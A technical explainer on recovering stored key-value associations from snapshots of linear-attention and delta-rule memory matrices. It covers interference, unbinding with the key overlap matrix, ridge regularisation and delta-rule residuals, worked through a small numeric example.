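# Reading stored key-value associations out of the memory matrices of linear-attention and delta-rule models

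## What is a memory matrix, and what does a snapshot of one contain?

A memory matrix is a grid of numbers that part of a language model uses to carry information forward from the text it has read. Models with such matrices are usually called linear-attention models or fast-weight models. They read text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token changes the numbers a little. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is. It accumulates associations, each made of a key, which works like an address, and a value, the content stored at that address.

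A snapshot is a copy of the matrices at one moment. In layers that use memory matrices, they are nearly the only record of the earlier text, so finding out what such a layer has retained requires examining them. Auditing a snapshot means recovering the stored associations from its numbers, which is difficult because all the associations are stored on top of one another in the same cells.

### Writing and reading

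Keys and values are vectors (lists of numbers). The inner product of two vectors with the same number of entries multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For two keys of length 1, it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so it measures how much the keys overlap. The outer product v kᵀ is a grid with one row for each entry of the value v and one column for each entry of the key k. Each cell holds the product of its row's entry in v and its column's entry in k.

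A small example, which returns in later sections, has two keys and two values:

k1 = (1, 0), k2 = (0.6, 0.8), v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (0, 1)

Both keys have length 1, and their inner product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, a considerable overlap. The outer products, written row by row, are v1 k1ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and v2 k2ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. To store both items, one adds the two grids:

S = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

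The model reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a query vector. The query k1 gives S k1 = (1, 0.6). The 1 is the value stored under k1, and the 0.6 is interference from the other item, whose key overlaps with k1 by that amount.

In a model the vectors come from the text. A layer receives a long vector x for each token, the hidden state, which represents the token in its context. The layer contains many heads, units that work side by side, each with a memory matrix of its own. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out what one head of the simplest kind does at every token:

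k = W_K x, v = W_V x, q = W_Q x

S ← S + v kᵀ

output = S q

Training fixes the weight matrices W_K, W_V and W_Q, while the memory matrix S starts at zero and changes with every token. At each token, the model writes to S before reading from it, so it can read back what it has just written.

This way of writing is called the additive rule, and it adds each new value without accounting for what the matrix already holds. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a program for running large models, gives a simple example of the resulting error. If the same key receives the value 1 and later the value 4, the next read returns 5 instead of 4. Newer models use the delta rule, which adds only the difference between the new value and what the matrix already returns for the key. Most also have decay gates, which shrink the old contents before each write.

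Practical models also process the vectors before writing them. Some pass the keys through a fixed function or scale them to length 1, so "key" here always means the vector that enters the outer product. Early linear transformers, as Irie and Gershman describe them, divide each read by the inner product of the query with a running sum z of all the keys, so a snapshot of one of those models is incomplete without z. Later designs have mostly dropped the division.

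The short convolution is more awkward for an auditor. It blends each token's key, value and query with those of the tokens just before it, usually over a window of four, so what a head writes at one token is already a mixture and can be mostly about an earlier token. *One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) gives some idea of how much this can matter by replacing the convolution with a mechanism that chooses its own weights within the same four-token window. In one of the paper's models, with about 340 million parameters, the largest weight in the key went to the previous token in 32% of windows.

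Throughout, S has d_v rows and d_k columns (the lengths of a value and of a key), a write adds v kᵀ, and a read is S q. Irie and Gershman use this layout, as do Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) in *Linear Attention Architectures*. SGLang's guide uses the transpose, with k vᵀ for the write and Sᵀ q for the read, as do Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) in *Gated DeltaNet-2*. The two layouts are easy to mix up because the matrix is square in many models, so the software raises no error. In the example above, the mistaken read even looks correct. Sᵀ k1 returns (1, 0), which matches v1 but is actually the key k1, because the two have the same entries.

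### How a transformer's cache differs

A standard transformer computes k, v and q in the same way but stores each token's key and value as a separate entry in a cache, which grows by one entry per token. To produce an output, the head takes the inner product of the query with every key in the cache. It then applies softmax to these scores, which exaggerates the differences between them and scales them to add up to 1, and averages the values using the results as weights. Because the entries stay separate, what the head stored at token 57 can be read directly from entry 57.

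Without the softmax, the two designs compute the same output. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the keys, and V the matrix whose columns are the values. Attention computes V softmax(Kᵀq). Removing the softmax leaves V(Kᵀq), which equals (V Kᵀ)q, and V Kᵀ is the sum of the outer products of each value with its key, which is S. Irie and Gershman point out that without softmax, even a cache that grows forever can do no more than a matrix of fixed size. The softmax is what lets a transformer pick one entry out of many.

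A memory matrix has no axis for token positions, and reading it doesn't select among the stored values. Every read returns the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query. A read with a stored key returns that key's value without interference from the other values only if all the keys are orthogonal to one another, and a 128-dimensional space has room for at most 128 such keys.

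### Origins

The arithmetic goes back at least to Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972), which proposed storing pairs of patterns as a sum of outer products and recalling one by multiplying the sum by its key. Kohonen showed that recall is perfect if the keys are orthogonal (at right angles), and called the error that appears otherwise "crosstalk". In a simulation, he superimposed two patterns of 140 elements in 4,000 randomly connected memory elements and recovered each, with some gaps, from a key that resembled it. Schmidhuber's *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) described a pair of neural networks in which the first learns to change the weights of the second, called "fast weights" because they change quickly. In this line of work, a network learns what to write and under which key, whereas Kohonen's keys were given. Linear attention was developed separately, to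 reduce the computation transformers need for long texts. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) proved that linear attention and fast-weight networks are formally equivalent.

### Which models have memory matrices

Some of the largest open-weight models now use memory matrices. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, both have 93 layers, 69 of which use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). KDA is a form of linear attention with the delta rule and a separate decay rate for each key channel (each entry of the key). Moonshot had tried the design in 2025 in a much smaller model, Kimi Linear. GLM-5.3-Flash also has KDA layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses a related layer, Gated DeltaNet, while NVIDIA's Nemotron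 3 models use Mamba-2, which has decay but writes by the additive rule.

All of these models are hybrids, in which some layers (roughly every fourth in Kimi K3) keep a per-token cache, because a fixed-size matrix cannot reliably return an exact detail from far back in a long text. Cerruti and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models with several kinds of linear attention and found that hybrids generally reached a lower loss (a measure of prediction error) than models without any full attention, though the hybrids trained somewhat more slowly. An auditor may therefore find an item in one of the caches even if it is missing from every memory matrix.

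A complete snapshot of Kimi K3's memory matrices contains about 109 million numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 96 attention heads, and codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that each KDA head has a 128 × 128 matrix. Across the 69 KDA layers, that makes 69 × 96 = 6,624 matrices of 16,384 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the snapshot takes up 3 MiB per layer and 207 MiB in all.

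By codepointer's figures, an ordinary cache for the same heads would take 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, so one layer's matrices take up as much space as a cache of 64 tokens. Kimi K3 accepts texts of up to 1,048,576 tokens. At that length, the matrices are about one sixteen-thousandth the size of a full cache, so they cannot hold every key and value.

Some servers already save snapshots while running a model. When two requests begin with the same text, a server can avoid repeated work by processing the shared beginning once. This is simple with a cache, because later tokens only add entries. But a memory matrix is updated in place, so the first request to continue would alter the matrix that the second one needs. SGLang therefore saves read-only copies of the matrices at certain points and gives each request its own working copy.

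The precision of these copies varies with the software. SGLang's figure for the state, about 54 MB on each of eight GPUs, fits 32-bit numbers, whereas codepointer's figure of 3 MiB per layer is based on 16-bit numbers. An auditor looking for faint traces needs to know which applies, because rounding alone can hide them. A saved state also includes small buffers for the short convolutions. Their size suggests that they hold the unblended keys, values and queries of the last three tokens, which would make those tokens much easier to recover than the rest of the text.

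### What an auditor asks, and with what access

An auditor wants to know which associations a snapshot holds, how accurately a read returns them, which token wrote each one, and whether the model uses them. How well the auditor can answer these questions depends on what is available besides the snapshot.

A snapshot alone may not be enough to determine which items the matrix holds. The example matrix S = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] is the sum of the two items given earlier, but it is also exactly the sum of two different items, namely the value (1, 0.6) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 0.8) under the key (0, 1). An auditor who has only the four numbers cannot tell which pair was stored. Nor can the auditor tell which item came first, because a sum is the same in any order. The auditor can still measure properties of the whole matrix, such as how many directions in it carry appreciable weight,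 but cannot tie those directions to words.

An auditor who has the model's weights can use them to turn words into keys. SGLang's guide uses the example of a text that mentions where a man named Zhang San lives. If the auditor suspects that the model processed such a text, they can run the model on a short sentence containing the name, record the key that each head computes, and use those keys to read the snapshot. A key obtained this way is a candidate key.

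The accuracy of a candidate key depends on the layer. In the first layer of Kimi K3, the key depends only on the token itself and, through the convolution, on the three tokens before it, so a correct guess at a four-token phrase reproduces the key. In higher layers, the hidden state also contains information from the rest of the text, so the candidate only approximates the key the head used. A weak response may then mean either that the item is absent or that the guess was poor.

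A read from one head of Kimi K3 returns a list of 128 numbers, and the auditor can also use the weights to trace what the later parts of the model would do with them. To find out whether the model uses an item, the auditor has to run the model from the saved state twice, once with the matrix intact and once with the item removed, and compare the outputs. In a hybrid model, this requires the caches of the other layers as well as the snapshot.

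The fullest access adds a write log, which records the keys, values and gates at every token. With the actual keys, the auditor no longer needs candidates. Under the additive rule, the auditor can trace an item to its token by calculating what each write contributes to the read. The write at token i contributes its value v_i multiplied by the inner product of k_i and the query. In the example, the read (1, 0.6) splits into (1, 0) from the first write and (0, 0.6) from the second.

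The drawback of a log is its size. For one KDA head, each entry contains a key, a value and a set of decay rates, 128 numbers each, plus one number for the strength of the write. That is 385 numbers per token, so the log is larger than the matrix after 43 tokens. An auditor who has the original text can avoid storing a log by running the model on the text again and recording the keys, values and gates. An auditor without the text or a log has only the snapshot and the weights.

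## What does a query with a known key return, and how can interference be measured and removed?

Even a query with a stored item's exact key usually returns the value plus interference from the other items. An auditor who knows all the keys can subtract this interference exactly, as long as there are not too many keys.

### Signal and interference

The additive rule, without decay, makes S the sum of v_j k_jᵀ over all items j. Multiplying this sum by one stored key k_i turns each k_jᵀ k_i into a single number, the inner product of two keys. Separating item i from the rest gives

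S k_i = v_i‖k_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(k_jᵀk_i)

where ‖k_i‖ is the length of k_i. The term in front of the plus sign is the signal, the wanted value multiplied by the squared length of its own key. The sum after it is the interference, in which every other value appears multiplied by the overlap between its key and k_i. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, derive the same split and rate a read by the squared length of the interference divided by the squared length of the signal.

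In the two-item example, reading with k1 returned (1, 0.6) instead of v1 = (1, 0). Reading with k2 = (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.6, 1) instead of v2 = (0, 1). Each read is the correct value plus 0.6 times the other value, and the ratio used by Zhong and colleagues is 0.36 for both.

In models that don't scale their keys to length 1, a longer key makes its own value easier to recover and the values of overlapping keys harder to recover. If k2 were twice as long, (1.2, 1.6), the read with k1 would be (1, 1.2), with more interference than signal. The read with the longer k2 would be (1.2, 4). Dividing that by the key's squared length, 4, gives (0.3, 1), which has less interference than the read with the original k2.

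### Reconstructing a value or choosing it from a list

The read (1, 0.6) is a poor reconstruction of (1, 0), since the error is 60% as long as the stored value. An auditor who already knows that the value must be either (1, 0) or (0, 1) can still identify it by choosing the candidate nearer to the read, which is 0.6 from (1, 0) and about 1.08 from (0, 1). The same method also identifies the correct value for the read with k2.

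Choosing the right value from a set of candidates is easier than reconstructing it, because interference only has to stay smaller than the signal in the directions that separate the candidates. Suppose all keys and values have length 1 and the values are orthogonal to one another. The inner product of the read with any value v_l is then the overlap k_lᵀk_i, which is largest when l = i. The auditor therefore picks the right value every time, even though no reconstruction is exact.

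That guarantee no longer holds when the same value is stored under more than one key. Suppose the model also stored (0, 1) under another key, (0.6, −0.8), which overlaps with k1 by 0.6 as well. The two contributions of 0.6 add up, so the read with k1 becomes (1, 1.2), which is closer to (0, 1) than to the correct value, (1, 0). Such repetition is likely in ordinary text, where words recur.

The result also depends on which other candidates the auditor lists. If (0.8, 0.6) is one of them, the original read (1, 0.6) is 0.2 away from it and 0.6 away from the true value, so the auditor would pick a value the model never stored. An accuracy figure for this kind of test therefore means little unless readers also know how long the list is and how similar its entries are. The same is true for trained probes that choose among a fixed set of answers.

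### Predicting interference from the keys

If the auditor has the keys, they can calculate how the reads will mix before touching the matrix. With the keys as the columns of K, as before, the key overlap matrix G = KᵀK contains the inner product of every pair of keys. In the example,

G = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]]

Each column of G lists the weight of each stored value in one read. The column for k1 is (1, 0.6), so a read with k1 returns 1 × v1 + 0.6 × v2. For a text of 1,000 tokens, G covers 499,500 different pairs of keys, and a computer can calculate their entries almost instantly. Large entries off the diagonal show which items the auditor should expect to find mixed together.

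How much harm an overlap does also depends on the values, which G does not include. If v2 were equal to v1, a read with k1 would return 1.6 v1, which is too long but points in the right direction. If v2 were −v1, the read would return 0.4 v1. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) analyzes the effect of the values in a model where a random function first expands each key into a longer vector of features. In that model, part of the error of a read with the exact key shrinks as the number of features grows, while the rest comes from the geometry of the stored representations and remains. When the values are correlated, the calculation includes the overlaps among the values as well as those among the keys.

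The overlaps in G also determine how much a new write disturbs an old item. *Memory by Design* (2026) defines the "confusion" of a write as the change it causes in the read at another key, relative to the change at the key it was meant for. If the keys have length 1 and the write goes along the incoming key, the confusion equals the overlap. With an overlap of 0.6, a write under k2 changes the read with k1 by 0.6 times as much as the read with k2. This holds for both the additive rule and the delta rule, because both write along the incoming key and differ only in what they write there. The paper proposes a layer that tracks uncertainty about the stored associations and uses it to adjust the direction of each write, which can bring the confusion below the overlap.

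### Measuring interference by self-recall

An auditor who has the true values as well as the keys can measure interference directly. They query the matrix with each stored key, subtract the value the model wrote under that key, and take the length of the difference. *LoLA* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2025) calls this the self-recall error. In the example, it is 0.6 for both items.

Their version divides the read by a running sum of keys, as early linear transformers do. In the example, this divides the read with k1 by 1.6, giving (0.625, 0.375) and an error of about 0.53. An auditor should compute the error with the same division as the model, or without it if the model has none. Otherwise the measurement mixes interference with a difference in scale.

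McDermott and colleagues mapped the error over time, with a row for each time step and a column for each stored pair. With linear attention alone, the first few pairs had small errors right after the model stored them, but the errors soon became large as more pairs arrived. A second set of maps subtracts each pair's initial error, which makes the growth easier to see. Some pairs also appear as bright columns because their errors were large throughout. Adding a sliding window, in which the model applies ordinary attention to the latest 64 tokens, only delayed the large errors until the pairs left the window.

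McDermott and colleagues experimented on two transformers from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. They converted both with a method called LoLCATs, which replaces ordinary attention with linear attention plus a sliding window and retrains on about 40 million tokens. When discussing the maps, they don't specify which model, layer or text they used. The maps are therefore good evidence that early items can deteriorate in a converted model, but we can't use them to estimate the rate of deterioration elsewhere.

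Interference is also likely to be greater in these models than in some others. LoLCATs passes keys through exponential functions, so every entry of every key is positive, and no two keys can be orthogonal. After the division, each read is an average of all the stored values, with nonzero weight on each. The read is therefore exact when only one pair is stored, but almost never when there are more. In a model whose keys can have negative entries, keys can be orthogonal, and contributions from different items can partly cancel.

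LoLA keeps pairs with large self-recall errors out of the matrix and stores them intact in a small separate cache. McDermott and colleagues tested this by hiding a seven-digit number among random sentences and asking the model for it. In texts of 512 tokens, the converted 8B model found the number 99.0% of the time, compared with 29.4% when the same extra cache held recent tokens instead. When they chose pairs by other scores, the best result was 52.0%. In texts of about 4,000 tokens, with larger caches of equal size, the model found the number 97.4% of the time with LoLA and 8.8% with recent tokens.

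These results show that the error identifies pairs worth saving, but they don't establish that saving them made the matrix much cleaner. To separate the two effects, McDermott and colleagues kept the difficult pairs out of the matrix and also hid them from the query. Accuracy was then 26% at 2,000 tokens and 14% at 4,000, against 24.6% and 8.8% for a model that put all the pairs into the matrix. With 50 samples per test, differences of this size could be due to chance. But the number the model had to retrieve may have been among the hidden pairs, in which case the test would understate the benefit. When the query could use the cache and the window but not the matrix, accuracy at 2,000 tokens fell to 14%, so the matrix contributed something.

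The main drawback of self-recall for an audit is that it requires the true values, which an auditor with only a snapshot and candidate keys doesn't have.

### Removing interference exactly

Because G describes how the reads mix, inverting it undoes the mixing. The matrix of all reads with the stored keys is S K. Since S = V Kᵀ, where the columns of V are the values,

S K = V KᵀK = V G

If the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others, G has an inverse, and multiplying by it recovers the values:

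V = S K G⁻¹

In the example,

G⁻¹ = [[1.5625, −0.9375], [−0.9375, 1.5625]]

so the auditor obtains v1 by taking 1.5625 times the read with k1 and subtracting 0.9375 times the read with k2. The first entry is 1.5625 × 1 − 0.9375 × 0.6 = 1, and the second is 1.5625 × 0.6 − 0.9375 × 1 = 0. The result is (1, 0), exactly the value stored. The mirror-image calculation gives (0, 1) for v2.

The correction also helps when a candidate key has nothing stored under it. Suppose the matrix holds only v1 under k1. A plain read with k2 returns (0.6, 0), which could be mistaken for a stored value. The corrected read returns (0, 0), because the plain read's result came entirely from the overlap between k2 and k1.

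The auditor can do the same calculation on the keys before reading. Multiplying S by a column of K G⁻¹ then returns one value without interference. In the example, the columns are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The vector (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with k1 and 0 with k2, so multiplying S by it returns exactly v1.

Paul Smolensky described these vectors in a 1990 paper on tensor product variable binding, a method for representing structures such as sentences in neural networks. His "roles" correspond to keys and his "fillers" to values, and a structure is the sum of the outer products of each filler with its role. Smolensky distinguished two ways to retrieve a filler. Exact unbinding uses a separate unbinding vector for each role and works whenever the roles are linearly independent. Self-addressing unbinding uses the role vector itself and returns the filler with intrusions from the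 others unless the roles are orthogonal. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) applies this vocabulary to linear attention and notes that a lossless read requires a query orthogonal to the keys of all the other items. Unbinding vectors are constructed to meet this condition, which stored keys rarely do.

An auditor can read with a stored key knowing only that key, but needs all the keys in the matrix to compute an unbinding vector. Adding an item therefore generally changes the unbinding vectors of the earlier items.

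The interference an auditor sees in a plain read, using a stored key as the query, may differ from the interference in the model's own reads. A model computes queries and keys with different weight matrices, so training could in principle push a query away from the stored key and towards the unbinding vector.

### How errors grow

If the snapshot of S contains an error matrix E, for example from rounding, the auditor recovers V + E K G⁻¹ instead of V. Multiplying by K G⁻¹ can enlarge an error by a factor of at most 1/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G. In the example, the eigenvalues of G are 1.6 and 0.4, so an error in S can grow by a factor of up to 1/√0.4 ≈ 1.58.

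Most of this growth affects the difference between the two values. Because the keys point in broadly similar directions, the two writes reinforce each other in S, which therefore stores the sum v1 + v2 strongly. Only the differences between the keys distinguish which value belongs to which key.

For two keys of length 1 with a positive overlap ρ, errors in the matrix can grow by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ) in the recovered values. This limit is 10 at an overlap of 0.99 and 100 at 0.9999. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds each number by up to about 0.4%. With the example's values, rounding the matrix could therefore distort the recovered values by up to about 4% at an overlap of 0.99 and 40% at 0.9999. If an auditor has only the reads S K, without S itself, errors in the reads can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is 100 and 10,000 in the same two cases.

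Errors in the keys can do even more harm, and they are common in the upper layers of a model, where an auditor without the original text has only approximate candidates. Suppose the auditor knows k1 exactly but guesses (0.8, 0.6) for k2. The guess might look like a good match, since it is about 16 degrees from the true key and has an inner product of 0.96 with it. The unbinding vector for v1 is then (1, −1.33), and reading with it returns about (1, −0.47). The interference has changed sign, and its magnitude has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.47.

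The formula removes interference among the items whose keys the auditor knows, but items with unknown keys still contaminate the result. For example, an auditor who knows k1 but doesn't know that k2 exists gets (1, 0.6) again. The method is therefore much more useful with a complete write log, or with the original text, than with a few guessed phrases.

### Ridge regularisation

The usual remedy for unstable inverses is to add a small positive number λ to the diagonal of G before inverting it:

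V̂ = S K (G + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and V̂ is an estimate of V. This method, called ridge regularisation, introduces a small systematic error but amplifies noise less. However close together the keys are, an error in S can now grow by at most a factor of 1/(2√λ), which is 5 for λ = 0.01.

For the example with λ = 0.1, the estimate of v1 is about (0.87, 0.07). Ridge has removed most of the interference and shrunk the signal by 13%. The table compares the three ways of reading this item. The last column gives the largest factor by which an error in S can grow in this one value, which is the length of the vector. (The figure of 1.58 applied to both values together.)

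| Method | Vector multiplied by S | Result for v1 = (1, 0) | Keys required | Largest error growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored key | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | k1 | 1.00 |
| Exact unbinding | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | k1 and k2 | 1.25 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | (0.87, −0.56) | (0.87, 0.07) | k1 and k2 | 1.04 |

A good λ depends on how noisy the snapshot is. If the entries of the error and of the values are independent and normally distributed around zero, the best λ is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the values. An auditor who knows the number format can use it to estimate the rounding error. Noise from unknown items is harder to estimate and usually isn't random.

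### More items than dimensions

Exact recovery becomes impossible when the matrix holds more items than a key has entries. The keys are then linearly dependent, and G has no inverse. Suppose the example gains a third item, v3 under the key k3 = (0, 1). Since k2 = 0.6 k1 + 0.8 k3, the matrix is

S = (v1 + 0.6 v2) k1ᵀ + (v3 + 0.8 v2) k3ᵀ

The auditor can recover the two sums in brackets but not the three separate values, because adding any vector w to v2 while subtracting 0.6 w from v1 and 0.8 w from v3 leaves S unchanged.

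The pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute when no inverse exists, still returns an answer. It selects the set of values with the smallest total squared length among all those that fit the matrix. For v2 it returns 0.3 v1 + 0.5 v2 + 0.4 v3. A plain read with k2 returns 0.6 v1 + v2 + 0.8 v3, which is exactly twice that, so for this item the correction only changes the scale. Ridge regularisation also always returns an answer, but it can't restore the lost information either.

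Sequences reach this limit early in practice. Keys in a head of Kimi K3 have 128 entries, so the full set of keys is linearly dependent by the 129th token. Decay can make the oldest writes too small to matter, which reduces the number of items the auditor has to separate. The auditor can still choose from a list beyond the limit, because that requires less information than reconstruction.

### Layers with a built-in correction

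Some models build a similar correction into every read. The Mesa layer, which von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made practical for larger models, maintains a second matrix H next to S. Leaving out the gates, it performs two updates at each token and then reads:

S ← S + v kᵀ

H ← H + k kᵀ

output = S (H + Λ)⁻¹ q

Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries that takes the place of λI. The formula gives the output of the linear map that minimizes the sum of squared errors over all the stored pairs plus a penalty for large entries. Von Oswald and colleagues, who call the memory matrix G, trace this kind of memory back to work by Kohonen and Ruohonen in 1973.

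It is the same correction as the auditor's, because ridge recovery uses K(G + λI)⁻¹, which equals (KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹K, and H is KKᵀ. In the example, H = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]. With Λ close to zero, (H + Λ)⁻¹ turns the query k1 into (1, −0.75), the unbinding vector for v1, and the output is (1, 0). H has one row and one column for each entry of a key, so it stays the same size however many items the model stores.

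A snapshot of a Mesa layer is more useful because it includes H, which lets the auditor correct the read for a single candidate key without a list of the others. H also narrows down what the matrix might contain. The other pair of items that produces the example's S, with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), would give a different H, [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Some ambiguity remains, because mixing the keys among themselves by a rotation, and the values by the same rotation, changes neither S nor H. If a model doesn't save H, the auditor has to rebuild it from a write log or by running the text again.

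Finding the corrected query takes extra computation. Von Oswald and colleagues used conjugate gradients, a method that approaches the solution step by step, and trained with 30 steps per read. When they let the calculation stop once it was accurate enough, the average fell to about 9 steps with no loss in performance. In most layers, one or two heads had a large condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of H + Λ) that grew with the length of the text, while it stayed low in the other heads. They also observed that the heads needing more steps often forget very little. If heads in other models behave the same way, correcting queries will take the most computation in the heads that retain information longest.

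Von Oswald and colleagues compared one-billion-parameter models that used different layers and were trained on the same 50 billion tokens. On a group of tests that require finding information in the text, MesaNet, which uses the best linear read, averaged 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for DeltaNet, 39.5% for Gated DeltaNet and 52.3% for a standard transformer. Each model learned its own keys and values during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the read. But the gap of more than ten points between MesaNet and the transformer suggests that correcting for overlaps recovers only a small part of what a fixed-size memory loses.

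Another approach is to make the correction when writing, so that plain reads have little interference. *Variational Linear Attention* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) writes the difference between the new value and the current read, as the delta rule does, but turns the direction of the write away from directions that earlier items have used. A trained projection determines which directions to protect. If the protected directions were the keys themselves, the formula would write the second item of the example along about (0.07, 1.00), almost at right angles to k1, and plain reads would return about (0.96, 0.07) for k1 and (0.10, 0.84) for k2.

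These reads contain much less interference than (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), but they aren't exact. The example contradicts Pandey and Singh's claim that their layer recovers the values exactly whenever the keys are linearly independent. The penalty in their formula only partly protects old directions, and the formula scales every write direction to length 1, which leaves the new value short of its target. Writing along (0, 1.25) instead would make both reads exact.

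Pandey and Singh tested two-layer models with 24 pairs to remember and keys of 32 entries. They report near-perfect recall for their own method, compared with 7.4% for linear attention and 1.0% for DeltaNet. In their version of DeltaNet, the gate β shrinks the whole matrix at every token instead of setting the strength of the write, as it usually does. That decay may explain the very low score, so the test gives little evidence of how the standard delta rule would compare.

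## How do the delta rule and decay change what the matrix stores?

In a delta-rule model, the calculation that removes interference from an additive matrix returns the residuals, the differences that the model wrote, instead of the original values. To recover the original values, the auditor also needs the order and strength of the writes. If the matrix decays, the auditor has to undo the decay factors too.

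### The delta rule as a gradient step

When a new key k and value v arrive, the matrix already returns something for k, namely S k. The squared error of that read is

L(S) = ½‖S k − v‖²

Its gradient, the direction of change in S that increases the error fastest, is (S k − v)kᵀ. A step of size β in the opposite direction gives the delta rule:

S ← S + β(v − S k)kᵀ

In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace the delta rule to the least mean squares algorithm of 1960. They show that the additive rule is a gradient step on a different loss, the negative inner product of the read with v. The gradient of that loss doesn't depend on how close the read already is to v, so the additive rule makes the same update even when the read already matches v.

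In a delta-rule model, each head computes β from the current token, usually as a number between 0 and 1. If the key has length 1, a read with k right after the write returns

(1 − β) × (old read) + β v

With β = 1, this is exactly v. With β = 0.5, it is halfway between the old read and v.

Key length matters more under the delta rule than under the additive rule. A write multiplies the error at its own key by 1 − β‖k‖². For a key of length 2 and β = 1, that factor is −3, so the write triples the error and reverses its sign. Delta-rule models therefore usually scale their keys to length 1. Some versions let β go up to 2, so a write can overshoot and leave part of the old read with the opposite sign.

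In the two-item example, the first write with β = 1 gives S = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], as before. The model then reads this matrix with k2 = (0.6, 0.8) and gets (0.6, 0). It subtracts that from v2 = (0, 1), which leaves the residual value u2 = (−0.6, 1), and adds u2 k2ᵀ. The result is

S = [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]

A read with k2 now returns (0, 1), exactly v2. A read with k1 returns (0.64, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), an error of length about 0.70, compared with 0.6 under the additive rule. The correction therefore makes the read of the new item exact but the read of the old one less accurate.

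This is true in general. If the model wrote item i with β = 1 and there is no decay, a later read with its key returns

S k_i = v_i + Σ_{j>i} u_j(k_jᵀk_i)

The sum includes only the items written after item i, whereas under the additive rule every other item interferes. Plain reads should therefore be most accurate for recent items if β was close to 1.

A single gradient step reduces the error for one item only. If the text kept alternating between the two items, each write would still leave an error on the other item, but that error would shrink from 0.70 to 0.42 to 0.25, and the reads would approach the solution that fits both items exactly. Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, change the direction of each write to reach the least-squares solution in one pass. In the example, with a negligible ridge term, their formula gives the write direction from earlier, (0, 1.25),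 which makes both reads exact.

The exact formula needs the inverse of a matrix built from all earlier keys, which is slow to compute during training. Tumma and colleagues trained models that use only the diagonal of that matrix. These models performed better than the corresponding models without the change, but they are harder to audit because a head reads the old value with one key and writes the residual under another, which also depends on the earlier keys.

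### Two expansions of the same matrix

There are two exact ways to write a delta-rule matrix as a sum with one term per token. Yang and colleagues derive both in order to train these models efficiently. In the residual form, each token contributes its residual value under its own key:

S = Σ_i u_i k_iᵀ, where u_i = β_i(v_i − Σ_{j<i} u_j(k_jᵀk_i))

This has the same form as an additive matrix, with u_i in place of v_i. In the example, u1 = v1 = (1, 0) because the matrix was empty at the first write, and u2 = (−0.6, 1). The two terms are [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]].

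The surviving-value form keeps the original values and applies the later erasures to the keys. Expanding the delta rule gives S(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ, so each write first multiplies everything already in the matrix by I − β k kᵀ. Over a whole text, this gives

S = Σ_i β_i v_i k_iᵀ (I − β_{i+1} k_{i+1} k_{i+1}ᵀ) … (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

where t is the last token. In the example, the second write multiplies the first item by

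I − k2 k2ᵀ = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

which turns v1 k1ᵀ into [[0.64, −0.48], [0, 0]]. The first item is still there with its original value, but its key has changed from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The new key is at right angles to k2, which is why a read with k2 returns nothing of v1. The second item contributes v2 k2ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]].

Both forms sum to the same S, but they divide it between the tokens differently, which matters when an auditor wants to trace content to its source. The second token's term, [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]], contains a negative amount of v1 because that token removed some of v1. In the surviving-value form, this removal appears as a change to the first item.

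### Recovering residuals and rebuilding values

If the auditor knows all the keys and they are linearly independent, the inverse of the key overlap matrix still separates the items. But since S = U Kᵀ, where the columns of U are the residual values, the result is

S K G⁻¹ = U

In the example, multiplying S by the unbinding vector (1, −0.75) returns (1, 0), which is both u1 and v1. Multiplying S by (0, 1.25) returns (−0.6, 1), which is u2 but not v2. The plain read with k2 already returned v2 exactly, so the correction made the read of the newest item worse. An auditor who treats a delta-rule matrix as an additive one will therefore make some of the most accurate reads less accurate.

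To rebuild the values, the auditor rearranges the formula for u_i:

v_i = u_i/β_i + Σ_{j<i} u_j(k_jᵀk_i)

For the second item, this gives (−0.6, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The sum adds back what the matrix returned for the key just before the write. It includes only earlier items, so the auditor has to know the order in which the items were written.

An auditor can't tell the order of the writes from the matrix alone. The same S would result if the model had first written (−0.6, 1) under k2 and then (0.64, 0.6) under k1. An auditor who assumed that order would recover those two values instead.

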